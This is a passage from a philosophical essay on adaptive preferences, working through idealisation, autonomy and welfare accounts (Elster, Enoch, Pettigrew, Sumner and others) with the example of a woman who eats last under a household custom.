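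These objections seem decisive against an adviser who ranks every possible life, but most choices require much less. The underfed woman doesn't need to know what it is like to be a pilot or a nun to find out that she would feel stronger with more iron. We often trust friends to compare two jobs they have tried, even though the first job changed them before they tried the second. An idealiser can ask what the woman would prefer if she knew much more about two options, and accept that there may sometimes be no answer. This is harder when the choice is between being a dutiful wife and being an independent woman, because the two options involve different characters. Her preference about food may depend on just this sort of choice.

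### Which changes are corrections?

Even if we could predict what would change the woman's mind, we would still have to decide which changes were improvements. *On the limits of idealized values* lists possible idealisations, including access to all relevant information, vivid acquaintance with the facts, the removal of biases, and the eventual outcome of argument or bargaining between people with different perspectives. These idealisations might give different answers. The woman might keep her preference after a month alone with the facts but lose it after a month of argument with other wives. If the elders of her community took part in the argument, she might end up more committed to her preference than before.

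Cable television in rural India, which Jensen and Oster studied, came closer to Brandt's procedure than most therapy does, because it repeatedly showed women vivid images of a different life. But it also made the wives on screen glamorous, and Brandt excluded the influence of prestige. If a viewer turned against wife-beating only because she wanted to be like those wives, Brandt couldn't count the change as a correction. Most of us would still welcome the change, because we already think the new attitude is better.

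An idealiser can say that a change in preferences is a correction if it results from true beliefs and valid reasoning. That standard is reasonable, but it is not obvious why a preference-satisfaction theorist should adopt it. In *On Preferences and Promises*, Regan (1985) asks Harsanyi what good it does a person to satisfy her true preferences and frustrate her actual ones when the two differ. One might answer that she will enjoy life more if she acts on her true preferences. Regan replies that she may not, because they may be harder to satisfy. And if enjoyment is the reason for correcting her preferences, then enjoyment seems to be what matters, although philosophers turned to preferences because they thought enjoyment wasn't enough.

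Enoch made a similar complaint about idealisation in *Why Idealize?* (2005). We read a thermometer in good light because the temperature doesn't depend on our reading, and good light helps us get it right. We would have the same sort of reason to consult an informed version of the underfed woman if some things were good for her whatever she wanted. But a preference-satisfaction theorist thinks that her preferences make things good for her, so there is no independent fact about what is good for her that better information could help her see.

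Perhaps the best answer is that people already treat their preferences this way. Someone who refuses olives because he imagines they taste like soap, then tries one and loves it, thinks he was wrong about olives, not merely that his preference has changed. If the underfed woman would think the same about an equal share of food after trying it for a year, it is fair to say she didn't know what she was turning down. This gives us some reason to trust informed preferences, including preferences for things wanted for their own sake. The comparison helps less if she would say after the year that she had enjoyed the food but still thought it should have gone to her husband.

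### The economists' version

Welfare economists face a similar problem. Experiments show that people's choices change with how the options are presented, so economists can no longer assume that choices reveal settled preferences. Many have tried to work out what people would choose if they made no errors. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend arranging options so that people are more likely to choose well but remain free to choose otherwise. Their standard for choosing well is what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

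In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that this approach imagines a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell that we could strip away. They see no reason to believe that these preferences exist. Suppose a man in a cafeteria takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter, and fruit when the fruit is. He may have his facts right and reason correctly, but find whatever he sees first more tempting. Even with unlimited powers of reasoning, he couldn't work out which he prefers independently of where they are, because logic doesn't determine how much he should like either one.

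Daniel Hausman has replied that economists can correct particular mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. If the man is allergic to nuts and chooses the cake because he wrongly thinks it contains none, we can tell that he has made a mistake without knowing his complete ranking of desserts. That seems right, but it doesn't tell us what he prefers when there is no such mistake to correct.

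The problem is worse if the setting has shaped a person's preferences over many years. *Libertarian Paternalism and the Problem of Preference Architecture* points out that governments often influence which preferences people adopt, so a government can't simply justify its policies by the preferences people already have. A custom about who eats first can also shape people's preferences. We can't find out what the underfed woman really prefers by removing the custom's influence, because she would then have grown up with some other custom, which would have influenced her too.

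### Correcting only known mistakes

Regan describes a more modest kind of idealisation. Jones wants to go to Chicago, but only to see his friend Brown, who has moved to Los Angeles without telling him. We can tell that the trip is a mistake without imagining a perfectly informed Jones, because he wants to go only because of a false belief, and going won't help him see Brown. Regan contrasts Jones with an adult who came to want artistic achievement because, as a child, she misunderstood what would please her parents, but who now wants it for its own sake. Modest idealisation would correct Jones's desire but not the artist's.

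The modest version avoids most of the objections to full information, because nobody has to know every possible life and the person whose preference we question can usually see for herself that she was wrong. It also works well against some false consciousness. If the underfed woman goes short because she thinks that women need less iron than men, we can show her that women of childbearing age generally need more. If she wants her children to be healthy but doesn't know that her own lack of iron can harm a baby she is carrying, telling her gives her a reason to eat more, based on something she already wants.

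Beliefs that mix facts with values are harder to correct. The woman may believe that nature intended wives to eat last. We can show her that wives in other places eat with their husbands, which is evidence against this, but she can still say that wives ought to eat last. We would need a moral argument to show that this is a factual error, and if we don't count it as one, her belief survives full information even though it may keep the custom going. In practice, she may also refuse to believe the evidence. When we idealise, we stipulate that she believes it, which can show that her preference depends on a mistake but doesn't help her give it up.

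Adaptive preferences needn't depend on a mistake. We could correct La Fontaine's fox, who decides the grapes are unripe, by letting him taste one, but that would teach nothing to a fox who had simply stopped wanting grapes. We might revive the second fox's appetite by making him picture grapes every morning, as Brandt's procedure requires. But making a former smoker picture cigarettes might also start him smoking again, without teaching him anything he didn't know when he quit.

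Regan pointed out that a utilitarian who corrects only mistakes about means must accept people's ultimate preferences, even those produced by ignorance or psychological domination. If the underfed woman has her facts right and eats too little for her husband's sake, this utilitarian has nothing to correct. Anyone who claims to correct her preferences anyway, by adding more vivid facts or a better-informed adviser, must predict how she would change and explain why we should prefer the woman she would become.

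## Does the history of a preference show that it is distorted?

We can also ask how the underfed woman came to want what she wants, instead of predicting what she would want if she knew more. She learned to go short under a custom that offered her no other way to be a good wife. An outside cause is not enough to make her preference suspect, because everyone's preferences have outside causes. Her neighbour may prefer rice to bread because her parents grew rice. Nor are limited options enough. Pettigrew notes that even the most privileged people face restricted choices, and often come to value what they can get more than they otherwise would. If that made their actions less than autonomous, there would be very little presumption against interfering with anyone. To test a preference by its history, we therefore have to say which causes are suspect, and why.

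### Behind the agent's back

Elster is suspicious of adaptation that happens "behind the back" of the person whose preference changes. He contrasts it with character planning, as when a man who will never be able to afford to travel deliberately takes up gardening so that he will want a life he can have. Elster thinks such planning is good for autonomy, or at least not bad in the way adaptation is. But both start from the belief that something is out of reach and end with a changed preference, so he needs to explain why only adaptation is a problem.

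Elster says that people who adapt tend to lower their wants further than their circumstances require, and usually disparage what they can't get. Planners can aim at exactly what is possible, and usually praise what they can get. But these are only tendencies. Colburn finds three attempts in Elster's work to define the distinction between adapting and planning, and argues that none succeeds.

Elster distinguishes adaptation, which he describes as a "purely causal process", from character planning, in which people use conscious strategies to shape their own character. But a planner's decisions presumably have causes too, and Elster doesn't argue otherwise, so causation can't distinguish adaptation from planning.

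An unconscious origin doesn't by itself show that a preference is distorted, because most preferences arise unconsciously. Being unconscious is closer to what "behind the back" suggests, but hardly anyone decides to become hungry before dinner or sleepy at bedtime, and eating and sleeping clearly don't threaten our autonomy.

Elster also says that drives shape adaptive preferences, whereas meta-preferences, or higher-order preferences, shape planned ones. Colburn returns to Friedman's example of a wife who doesn't want to wash the dishes and wishes she were more obedient. She may have formed that wish because her society had no place for an independent woman. If the wish then quietly suppresses her reluctance, Elster has to call the result character planning, although the whole process looks like adaptation. Conversely, someone who is always hungry may deliberately cultivate a taste for cheap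 food so that she can afford more of it. Hunger is clearly a drive, so Elster has to call her new taste adaptive, although she planned it.

Elster never defines autonomy but treats it as whatever remains after we remove the desires shaped by adaptation and other irrational mechanisms. Colburn points out that Elster therefore can't explain what is wrong with adaptation by saying that it undermines autonomy.

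### Covert influence

Colburn therefore starts by defining autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. This needn't involve much deliberation. A talented geneticist and pianist may go into cancer research without ever weighing science against music, and still be following her own judgement, because she would endorse her choice if she thought about it. But her judgement must also be independent. According to Colburn, it isn't independent if it results from covert influence, which means that its explanation is hidden from her and would no longer be the explanation if she knew about it.

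Colburn borrows an example from Roger Crisp. A cinema inserts single-frame advertisements for ice cream into a film, too brief for anyone to notice, and in the interval people want ice cream. They think they want it because it is delicious. If they found out about the advertisements, they might give up the desire, come to see it as an unwelcome craving, or decide that they had good reasons to want ice cream anyway. In any of these cases, Colburn thinks, the hidden frames alone could no longer explain a sincere and untroubled desire.

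A person's own account of her commitments is usually part of the correct explanation of them. If Colburn says he practises the harp because he thinks playing it well is valuable, other people will normally explain his practising the same way. They won't accept a brainwashed cult member's explanation of her commitment, however rapturously she describes her conversion. Similarly, the fox says he doesn't want the grapes because they are sour, but he couldn't go on believing they were sour if he realised that he believed it only because he couldn't reach them. A character planner, by contrast, knows why she is changing her wants. She might even ask an expert to change them by a method she doesn't understand, provided she made the decision openly.

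This avoids the objection about hunger and sleep, because a person can learn why she is hungry and stay hungry for the same reason. But in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) denies that Colburn has shown anything wrong with preferences produced by covert influence. He suspects that Colburn confuses the causes of a preference with the reasons that might justify it, and overlooks that what sustains a preference may differ from what started it. Suppose a filmgoer learns that hidden advertising frames made her want ice cream, and she still wants it. Learning this can't change how her desire began. She would never have cited the frames to justify it, but nobody justifies a liking for rice by saying that their parents grew it, either.

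Colburn could add that covert influence matters only if the person would reject her preference once she learned where it came from. Bruckner sees signs that Colburn would welcome this condition. Under it, the contented filmgoer's preference would not count as distorted, but, as with Christman's test, neither would the preference of an underfed woman who was grateful for her upbringing.

The underfed woman may not have been influenced covertly. Her mother told her every day that good wives eat last, and she can repeat the lesson herself. Colburn might answer that a further cause is hidden from her, which is that she thinks little of an equal share because she could never have one. Perhaps she couldn't admit this to herself and keep the preference, but people do openly say things like "I stopped wanting it when I saw I would never get it, and I'm happier now." Colburn also mentions David Zimmerman's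 worry about self-abnegation, in which a person with drastically limited options consciously tries to get rid of the desires that make her unhappy. If the underfed woman had set out to do this and succeeded, nothing about the process would have been covert, but it would be strange to find her preference less worrying for that reason.

### Manipulators and customs

Hypnotists and advertisers intend to change what people want, but a custom about who eats first may have no author, and the women who pass it on may believe in it as sincerely as anyone. The mother who scolded her daughter for reaching for more rice may have hoped to spare the girl worse scoldings from her future in-laws, and probably wasn't trying to benefit the girl's future husband.

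The difference matters for deciding whom to blame, but it is less clear that it affects whether a preference is the woman's own. Imagine two villages where girls hear the same stories, get the same scoldings, and grow up with the same preference. In the first village, husbands made up the stories long ago to keep more food for themselves, while in the second the stories developed by accident. It would be odd if only the girls in the first village had distorted preferences.

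Manipulation also tends to depend on secrecy, because people resist it when they notice it, whereas oppression can work openly through penalties that everybody knows about. A test for hidden influences is therefore better at detecting the influence of an advertiser than that of a custom. A test for manipulators may find none, even where people are oppressed.

We could add coercion and perhaps a few other causes to the list of suspect ones, but Enoch has several doubts about this approach. Deeply oppressed people may not have been coerced or manipulated, and a list doesn't tell us what its items have in common. He also doubts that we can say what counts as coercion or manipulation without making moral judgements. For example, a shopkeeper who won't hand over rice until you pay isn't coercing you, but a thief who demands payment for returning your rice is. We have to know whose rice it was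 to tell the two cases apart.

### Preferences shaped by injustice

If moral judgements are needed anyway, we may as well ask directly whether someone wronged the person. Enoch proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if unjust conditions that violate the person's rights or entitlements shaped it in the appropriate way. By autonomy he means nonalienation, since the underfed woman still has the final say about what she eats. But he thinks that if she acts on a preference shaped by injustice, she is more like a pawn in someone else's game than the author of her own life, even if she fully endorses the preference.

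La Fontaine's fox passes this criterion. He may have stopped wanting the grapes for a bad reason, but nobody violated his rights by letting them grow on a high trellis. Enoch imagines a different case, in which the fox was entitled to the grapes and could easily have reached them until Aesop moved them away for the sake of a story. If the fox now stops wanting them, his preference isn't fully his own.

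Enoch prefers to judge what people want by its history rather than its content. If we used unjust means to replace someone's bad preference with a good one, he thinks the new preference would be less than autonomous, even though we couldn't object to its content. He also thinks that a preference with almost any content could be someone's own. For example, a woman might starve herself for her husband purely out of love, in a place where no custom expects it. Pettigrew makes the same point with Virginia Woolf's "Angel in the House", a woman so unselfish that she takes the leg of the chicken and sits in the draught. If a man from a fairly equal society had reached the same habits through reflection, we might think him strange but almost admirable.

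Enoch says that for an injustice to shape a preference "in the appropriate way", it must typically be an injustice against the person whose preference it is. The underfed woman's husband presumably acquired his liking for third helpings from the same custom, but the custom doesn't wrong him, so his preference may be entirely his own. The preference must also be responsive to the injustice, not merely a result of it. Suppose a kidnapper locks someone in a room for years with little in it but a piano, and the prisoner grows to love playing and continues after his release. Without the kidnapping he might never have touched a piano, but Enoch doesn't think his love of it is any less his own, because it isn't responsive to the injustice of his imprisonment. Enoch admits that he can't state the required connection precisely, and relies on our recognising it when we see it.

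Autonomy comes in degrees on this account. A preference is less autonomous the more serious the injustice that helped cause it, and the larger the role of that injustice relative to other causes. If other causes would have produced the same preference without the injustice, it may still be autonomous. This eases the worry that few of our preferences would count as autonomous, since on a demanding theory of justice many of them have some injustice in their history. Enoch finds it sad but not implausible that many are less than fully autonomous, and he calls this a worry about politics rather than about his theory.

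Enoch also accepts that two people with the same hardships and the same contentment may differ in autonomy. Two women might have learned as children to want little food, one because the rains kept failing and the other because a landlord took the harvest. Neither has any inner conflict. On Enoch's criterion, only the landlord's victim need have an autonomy deficit, although the two women may think and feel alike. This seems to be the wrong distinction for deciding whether it would be good for them to eat more. It makes more sense when the landlord defends himself by pointing to his tenant's contentment, because he produced that contentment by wronging her.

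### The activist

Pettigrew argues that some preferences count as distorted under Enoch's criterion even though they seem perfectly autonomous. He describes a gay man in a severely homophobic society who faces attacks in the street, police intimidation and insecure work. The man prizes self-sufficiency and would much rather overcome this oppression alone. When he sees that he can't, he grudgingly joins a group of activists and chafes at their commitment to acting together. Over time he comes to value working with them, until it is part of what gives his life meaning. Even if he could now end the homophobia by himself, he would prefer to do it with his allies.

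His preference has adapted, because he formed it when acting alone wasn't available, and the oppression made acting alone useless. Yet Pettigrew hesitates to say that his choices are any less his own.

The activist's case differs from the kidnapped pianist's in the respect that matters for Enoch's view, so Enoch would have difficulty treating them alike. The activist's work is a response to injustice, and he values it partly as one, whereas the piano had nothing to do with the wrong of the kidnapping. If a preference is suspect when it is responsive to the injustice that shaped it, the activist's preference looks more suspect than the pianist's.

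The criterion applies to any preference that injustice shaped in the appropriate way, whether or not it is adaptive. So although Enoch might instead reply that the man's preference isn't adaptive in Enoch's narrow sense, because he learned what collective work is like by doing it, this wouldn't defend the criterion, even if it seems a fair description of many activists. Enoch also allows that people can make a preference their own by endorsing it with a full understanding of how they acquired it, which provides a better reply. The activist could surely do this, but he would then have lacked some autonomy until he did, and it is hard to see what he was missing.

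Pettigrew also imagines a society that believes men are born morally wise, and so never criticises, punishes or restricts boys. It raises girls much as many parents now raise all their children, giving them plenty of freedom but punishing selfishness, cruelty and violence. The men end up with rotten values and the women with sound ones. The women's values adapted to restrictions that the society imposed because it thought less of women, but Pettigrew is reluctant to say that those values lack any autonomy.

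This example is less persuasive than that of the activist. Enoch already holds that a preference improved by unjust means can be less than autonomous, so he could accept the result. He could also question whether the discipline wronged the girls, since they got the moral education every child should have. The reason for giving it only to them was insulting, but perhaps that insult had little to do with how they learned not to hit people.

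### A society that satisfies the preferences it creates

Pettigrew also objects that Enoch's criterion may be circular. To apply it, we need to know whether a society is unjust. But Pettigrew suggests that part of what makes a society unjust is that people in it don't get what they prefer, or get it only because their preferences have adapted in a bad way.

Enoch imagines a society in which the roles open to women involve caring for others, while those open to men reward pursuing their own interests. The women grow up moderately altruistic and the men moderately self-centred. Neither preference is bad or irrational in itself, and everyone gets a role that suits them perfectly, because they formed their preferences to fit the roles. We would hesitate to call this society oppressive if the women's preferences are sound, since it satisfies them, but satisfying them is no defence if they are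 distorted. Yet Enoch tells us to find out whether the preferences are distorted by asking whether the society is oppressive.

In effect, the society is oppressive if and only if the women's preferences are distorted, and their preferences are distorted if and only if the society is oppressive. Both conditions hold if the society is oppressive and the preferences are distorted, but they also hold if neither is the case. Pettigrew's complaint is that there may be no fact that makes one answer right, rather than that the right answer would be hard to discover.

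Enoch partly anticipates this by saying that the injustice must not consist in the damage to autonomy that it is supposed to explain. So we have to find some other wrong, which is easy in most real cases. The underfed woman's husband eats more than he needs, and other people punish women who object. We can call that unjust without first deciding whether her preference is her own. In the society of carers, we could ask who owns the houses and what happens to a woman who would rather not care for anyone.

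Suppose, however, that the women own half the houses and that no woman ever wants a different role. If we can find no independent wrong, then under Enoch's rule we seem to have no grounds for criticizing the society, and a society that shapes its members thoroughly enough may leave us with nothing else to object to. Enoch does accept that an earlier violation of autonomy can explain why a later preference is less than autonomous. We would then need to look at how the girls came to want to be carers. They may have learned it from stories, from slaps, or from looking after a younger brother and enjoying it, and these differences seem to matter.

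### Room and resources for agency

In his essay for the Blog of the APA, Pettigrew still thinks that a preference is suspect only if it comes from strong social pressure that arises from injustice. But he now argues that some preferences with this history can ground effective consent, depending on how the pressure produced them.

Sometimes people acquire a preference to protect themselves. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a friend who offers you her ornament grew up in a family that punished her for wanting anything. Becoming generous was safer than pretending to be, because a pretence could slip. In another example, a patient agrees to an experimental operation that might cure him or kill him. Without it, his illness will leave him unable to work. Every film, school lesson and political discussion he remembers has taught him that only a productive life is worth living, so he believes this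 and would rather die than live unproductively. Pettigrew thinks that neither the friend nor the patient gives fully effective consent.

Pettigrew contrasts them with Holt, who has never wanted children. Holt's society penalises childless people, and Holt's partner adds to the pressure. Holt gives in and has a child, still not wanting one. But looking after the child changes how Holt sees the work. Imaginative games that once seemed dull and repetitive now seem a way to bond, and correcting the child seems less like bullying and more like helping someone find out who they want to be. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, he thinks the consent is fully effective.

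He attributes the change to attention, and compares Holt to a mother-in-law in an example by Iris Murdoch. The mother-in-law at first thinks her daughter-in-law unpolished and undignified. After reflecting on her carefully, she finds her refreshingly simple and spontaneous, though the daughter-in-law needn't have changed.

Pettigrew explains the difference between these cases by how much opportunity for agency each leaves. Someone who faces severe punishment for having the wrong preferences has little room to decide which to have. The patient has more room, but his society has denied him the resources to use it, such as other ways of thinking about what makes a life worthwhile. Holt's society and partner forced Holt into prolonged contact with a child, but then left Holt to make up their own mind about it. All of them keep more agency than a victim of involuntary hypnosis, who has no say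 in which preferences to have.

This proposal gives the right result for the activist. His society's oppression drove him into the group, but nobody punished him for disliking its meetings, and he came to value the work by doing it. The underfed woman had neither room nor resources. Her family scolded her for wanting more, and she never met a wife who ate with her husband. The proposal also explains why the society of carers seems worse if girls learn to care by being slapped than if they learn by looking after a brother.

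But the underfed woman has also had years of close contact with what she prefers. Three times a day she watches her husband and sons enjoy food that she gave up. Perhaps she once thought of serving them as drudgery, and now sees it as the way she holds her family together. Something very similar happened to Holt. Pettigrew can reply that the woman made up her mind under threat, but so did Holt. Holt's society still penalised people who didn't take to parenthood, and no parent can easily hand a child back.

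It is also hard to distinguish attention from rationalisation. The experiments on choice suggest that people come to think somewhat better of what they have chosen, and a parent who has given up a great deal for a child has a strong motive to find the games meaningful. To the parent, rationalising might feel the same as noticing something that was already there. The hostages in the Stockholm bank vault came to see the robbers more kindly after days of enforced contact, but few people would say that the hostages had discovered how good the robbers were. We trust the mother-in-law in Murdoch's example largely because we assume that the young woman really is refreshing. If attention counts only when it reveals what a thing is like, we need some view of what the thing is like, and we can't get that view from the history of the preference.

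Accepting Holt's present preference also does not mean accepting what produced it. Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that some experiences transform people so much that the same adaptive preference can be objectionable for its holder from one point in time and unobjectionable from another. Holt had good reason to resist becoming a contented parent before the birth, but may have no reason to regret it afterwards. It was still wrong to pressure Holt into having the first child, even if nobody wrongs Holt by taking the second "yes" at face value.

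Finally, Pettigrew's proposal has the same circularity that he found in Enoch's. He applies it only to pressure that arises from injustice, so we have to decide whether the society of carers is unjust before we can use it. If he dropped the requirement of injustice and looked only at room and resources, we would have to say that most people's kindness is not fully their own, or explain how much room is enough. Even loving parents punish a small child for biting, and no child has access to more than a fraction of the world's ways of thinking. Pettigrew acknowledges that he is setting aside the question of why pressure from a just society should be different.

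### Is adaptation to blame?

All these theories assume that some adaptive preferences are faulty because of how people came to have them. Bruckner is more inclined to leave such preferences alone. He thinks that many are perfectly rational, and that a person can tell the good ones from the bad by appraising them herself. He now says that she should reflect on how she formed the preference as well as on what it is for. The teenager who came to prefer philosophy to composing can think about the day her teacher discouraged her and the life she has now, and be glad of both. It would be silly to tell her that she ought to keep wanting to compose.

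This is sensible advice for the teenager, and for most of us, who have adapted to something. It helps much less with the underfed woman, because she too may reflect on both and be glad. Enoch raises a different objection, to Bruckner's claim that a person deciding what to do needn't give a preference less weight because it is adaptive. Enoch says that if she doesn't know it is adaptive, she will of course give it the usual weight, but we learn nothing about adaptive preferences from that. If she knows and still has the preference, her situation is so unusual that he doesn't trust our judgements about it. He seems to exaggerate how unusual it is, since plenty of people know that they came to love a town because they couldn't afford to leave it.

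In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, Dale Dorsey (2018) objects to treating adaptive preferences as a reason to revise our theories of morality, welfare or justice. He argues that if something is wrong with such a preference, it is wrong for some reason other than being adaptive.

We can check this by looking for adaptation without the fault, and for the fault without adaptation. Dorsey's example of a trumpeter who becomes a trombonist illustrates the first. Suppose the only band in town has enough trumpets but needs a trombone, and the trumpeter takes up the trombone and comes to like it better. His preference is as adaptive as the fox's, but it would be perverse to give it less weight when we ask what is good for him. For the second, suppose the underfed woman had grown up with plenty of food and an equal share, and one morning simply found herself wanting to eat too little so that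 her husband could overeat. She wouldn't have adapted to anything, but we would be just as worried about her health.

Both checks support Dorsey. Someone might object that adaptation is a fault only when injustice causes it, and that the trumpeter suffered no injustice. But then the injustice explains what is wrong, as Dorsey would expect. Another objection might be that adaptation sometimes involves bad reasoning, as when a person quietly changes what she means by a good job so that the one she has will qualify. That would be a real fault, but it would be equally a fault in someone who changed her standards out of vanity, with every job open to her.

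Even if adaptation is not itself a fault in a preference, it might be evidence of one. People often adapt because they have lost something worth having, so an adaptive preference may be a sign of deprivation and a reason to look for it. Once we have measured the deprivation directly, though, we learn little more from the adaptation. If a doctor already knows that the underfed woman is anaemic, learning why she stopped wanting meat doesn't make the diagnosis more certain.

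The history of a preference is more useful when we can't measure what the person is missing. Suppose we think the fox's grapes are equally likely to be sour or sweet, and that an impartial fox would call them sour nine times out of ten if they were sour and one time in ten if they were sweet (the numbers are invented). If an impartial fox says the grapes are sour, we should be 90 per cent confident that he is right. But if our fox would have called any grapes sour after failing to reach them, his saying so should leave us at 50 per cent. His history gives us a reason not to rely on his opinion of the grapes, but it isn't evidence that they are sweet.

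The same is true of much that the underfed woman tells us about her life. If she would have thought little of independence whatever it was like, because she could never have it, her low opinion isn't evidence either way about whether it would suit her. If she later lives independently for a year and still thinks little of it, her opinion deserves more trust, even though it began as an adaptation. But a strict preference-satisfaction theorist can't reason this way, because he thinks her preferences make things good for her wherever they came from.

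## Can a standard of welfare identify distorted preferences?

The history of the underfed woman's preference may give us reason to distrust her low opinion of an equal share, but it can't show whether an equal share would be better for her. To judge that, we need a view about what makes a life go well. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, her preference for going short helps to determine what is good for her, so we can't use her welfare as an independent test of that preference. If welfare is something else, we can say that she prefers what is worse for her, but we then have to defend an account of welfare that she may reject.

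### Scoring two lives

Suppose a reform would give her enough food and a say in how the household spends its money, and within a few years her preferences would change to suit her new life. We can score how well her current life and her new life would each satisfy her present preferences, and then do the same for her later preferences. The scores are invented and run from 0 to 10.

| | Old life | Reformed life |
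|---|---|---|
| Her present preferences | 6 | 5 |
| Her preferences after the reform | 2 | 8 |

She slightly prefers her present life to the reformed one, perhaps because she would be ashamed to eat as much as her husband, so she would turn down the reform if an official asked her now. After the reform, she would much prefer her new life, be glad of the change and hate to go back. A preference-satisfaction theorist has to decide which of these preferences count, and the claim that welfare is getting what one prefers doesn't settle that.

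We can compare the two lives as she would actually live them only if a point means the same in both rows. She scores 6 if nothing changes and 8 after the reform, so the reform seems to make her better off. But if we halve the numbers in the second row, to 1 and 4, the old life scores higher, by 6 to 4, even though her later preferences still favour the reformed life. We can't tell from either set of preferences which version is right. Economists have the same difficulty when they compare two people's satisfaction, and it remains even when both sets of preferences belong to one woman.

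In his essay *Sour grapes*, Elster imagines that the Industrial Revolution made people's wants rise faster than their ability to satisfy them. Beforehand, they preferred their old way of life. Afterwards, they would have been miserable without what industry had brought them, but their frustrated desire for further progress left them less satisfied than before. Utilitarians who use only people's rankings can't recommend anything in a case like this. Those who assume a common scale can, but Elster thinks they will sometimes recommend the wrong thing.

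The reform could do the same to the woman. Suppose that once she was eating properly she also wanted an education, which she couldn't get. Her new preferences might then score the reformed life at 5 instead of 8, and still score the old life at 2. She would be appalled if anyone proposed taking her back, yet her welfare would have fallen from 6 to 5, so a utilitarian with a common scale would have to regret the reform. Elster answers that the smallest loss of welfare can't always count for more than the largest gain in autonomy. He admits that his argument has a gap, since some of the frustration might come from unrealistic expectations, which a utilitarian could discount. His answer also gives us a reason to favour the reform even if it makes the woman worse off, so we would no longer be using her welfare to judge her preference.

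Even worse, comparing scores across the rows can favor indoctrination over reform. Suppose her husband's family used years of sermons and stories to make her want exactly the life she has and nothing else. By those preferences, the old life would score 10. If the reform is good for her because 8 is more than 6, indoctrination would be better still, and the family would not have to give up any rice.

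If indoctrination could make people rate any life a 10, every policy would satisfy them equally, and satisfaction would give us no reason to choose one policy over another. This is the limiting case of Elster's argument, and his example of a farm labourer comes close to it. If the man would prefer the country whenever he lived there, and the city whenever he lived there, we needn't consider his preferences. Elster calls this a breakdown of the theory for a utilitarian who has only rankings to go on. Actual adaptation is less thorough. Colostomy patients who had grown used to their condition would still have given up some of their remaining life to be rid of it. But partial adaptation can mislead us too, because every point it adds to people's rating of their old life makes reform look less worthwhile.

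### Changing the preference instead of the world

A preference-satisfaction theorist may object that indoctrination removes the woman's preferences rather than satisfying them. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, asks whether this difference matters to a utilitarian. She counts a preference as satisfied when what the person prefers is the case, whether or not the person knows it. If Ann wants an apple and has a banana, we can give her an apple or get her to want the banana. Getting her to want the banana never satisfies her wish for an apple, but it leaves her with a satisfied preference and no frustrated one, which is all that maximising satisfaction requires.

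Changing a person's preference is sometimes also the kinder course. Zinke describes a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve. Her parents would do well to interest her in painting or sport instead. But Zinke also imagines a machine that deletes every frustrated preference and makes people want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon were even, they would passionately want it to be even. A utilitarian who cares only about total satisfaction seems obliged to connect everyone to the machine.

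People would presumably object to having their preferences altered, but their objection is itself a preference, and Zinke points out that the machine could remove it first. She suggests that we satisfy people's actual preferences where we can and change them only where we can't. This rule gives the right result for both the pop star and the machine, but Zinke finds nothing in preference utilitarianism to justify it. We would have to appeal to something else, such as the value of being the author of one's own preferences.

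The rule also does little for the underfed woman. Her actual preference is to eat less than an equal share, and the custom already satisfies it. To apply the rule when she was eighteen and still wanted an equal share, we would have had to ask whether she could have one. Her family could easily have given it to her but refused. If we treat their refusal as a fixed fact, like the teenager's voice, then under the rule we should have talked her out of wanting more.

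Someone might try to stop the machine by counting only frustrated preferences and giving no credit for satisfying preferences we have created. There would then be no point in making people care about fish, but erasing the woman's wish for food would still be as good as feeding her.

### Happiness

Hedonists can, at least in principle, compare lives on a common scale by asking how pleasant each would be. If the woman would feel better over the years in the reformed life, they can say that she prefers what is worse for her. She might well feel better, since she would be less tired and might soon get over the shame.

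Happiness can adapt as preferences do, and LibreTexts treats adaptation as a problem for both happiness and preference theories of welfare. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, counts the gain in happiness as a reason in favour of adaptation. He defends what he calls Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, in which a person drops a desire because she is unlikely to satisfy it. She avoids disappointment, stops worrying about something she can't control, no longer feels the discomfort of wanting it, and can give her time to other things. Unlike La Fontaine's fox, she needn't deceive herself about what she gives up.

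These are good reasons to get over a former lover, and equally good reasons for the woman to stop wanting an equal share while she can't have one. A hedonist can accept this and add that she would be happier still with the food. But if her upbringing has shaped her so that the food wouldn't make her happier, the hedonist has no grounds for saying she is worse off without it. Nussbaum, following Sen, objects that going without nourishment matters in itself, not only because the person minds.

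Breakey suggests that we can find out which deprivations matter by looking for the ones people can't adapt to. When people learn that nothing they do makes any difference, they tend to become resigned and passive, not content. He thinks this may show that having some control over one's life is a need and not just a want. If we recorded where adaptation fails, we would have the beginnings of a list of human goods based on psychology. Food would be on it, since a starving person can't become well by getting used to starvation. But the list would be perverse as a complete standard, because it would leave out anything people could learn to be happy without. If a society raised women never to miss reading, for example, the standard would imply that they don't need to read. Breakey can accept this objection, because he claims only that the list must include at least the goods whose absence people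 can't adapt to.

### Informed and autonomous happiness

The philosopher L. W. Sumner tried to let people's own outlook determine their welfare without counting contentment that others had engineered. In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), he takes happiness to be satisfaction with one's life, which involves feeling that it is going well and judging that it meets one's own standards. Happiness amounts to welfare only if it is informed and autonomous. A woman who is happy because she trusts a deceitful partner may decide, when she finds out, that those years went less well than she had thought, or that they were good years anyway. Sumner leaves that judgment to her. However, her happiness isn't autonomous if indoctrination or similar conditioning gave her the standards by which she judges her life.

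This deals well with the woman whose in-laws bring her to a contentment of 10, because she is happy but not autonomously so. Sumner also accepts what people say about their own lives unless there is good reason to doubt it, so a critic can't dismiss the underfed woman's word just because he would dislike living as she does.

But Sumner needs a test of autonomy, and tests based on endorsement give a different result from Enoch's historical test in the case of the underfed woman. Even if her contentment isn't autonomous, that shows only that the 6 doesn't establish that her life is going well, and it gives us no other number to use. If we used her happiness after the reform, new neighbours, teachers and television programmes would have shaped the standards behind the 8. We would have to explain why their influence respected her autonomy when her mother's didn't.

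### Nussbaum's capabilities

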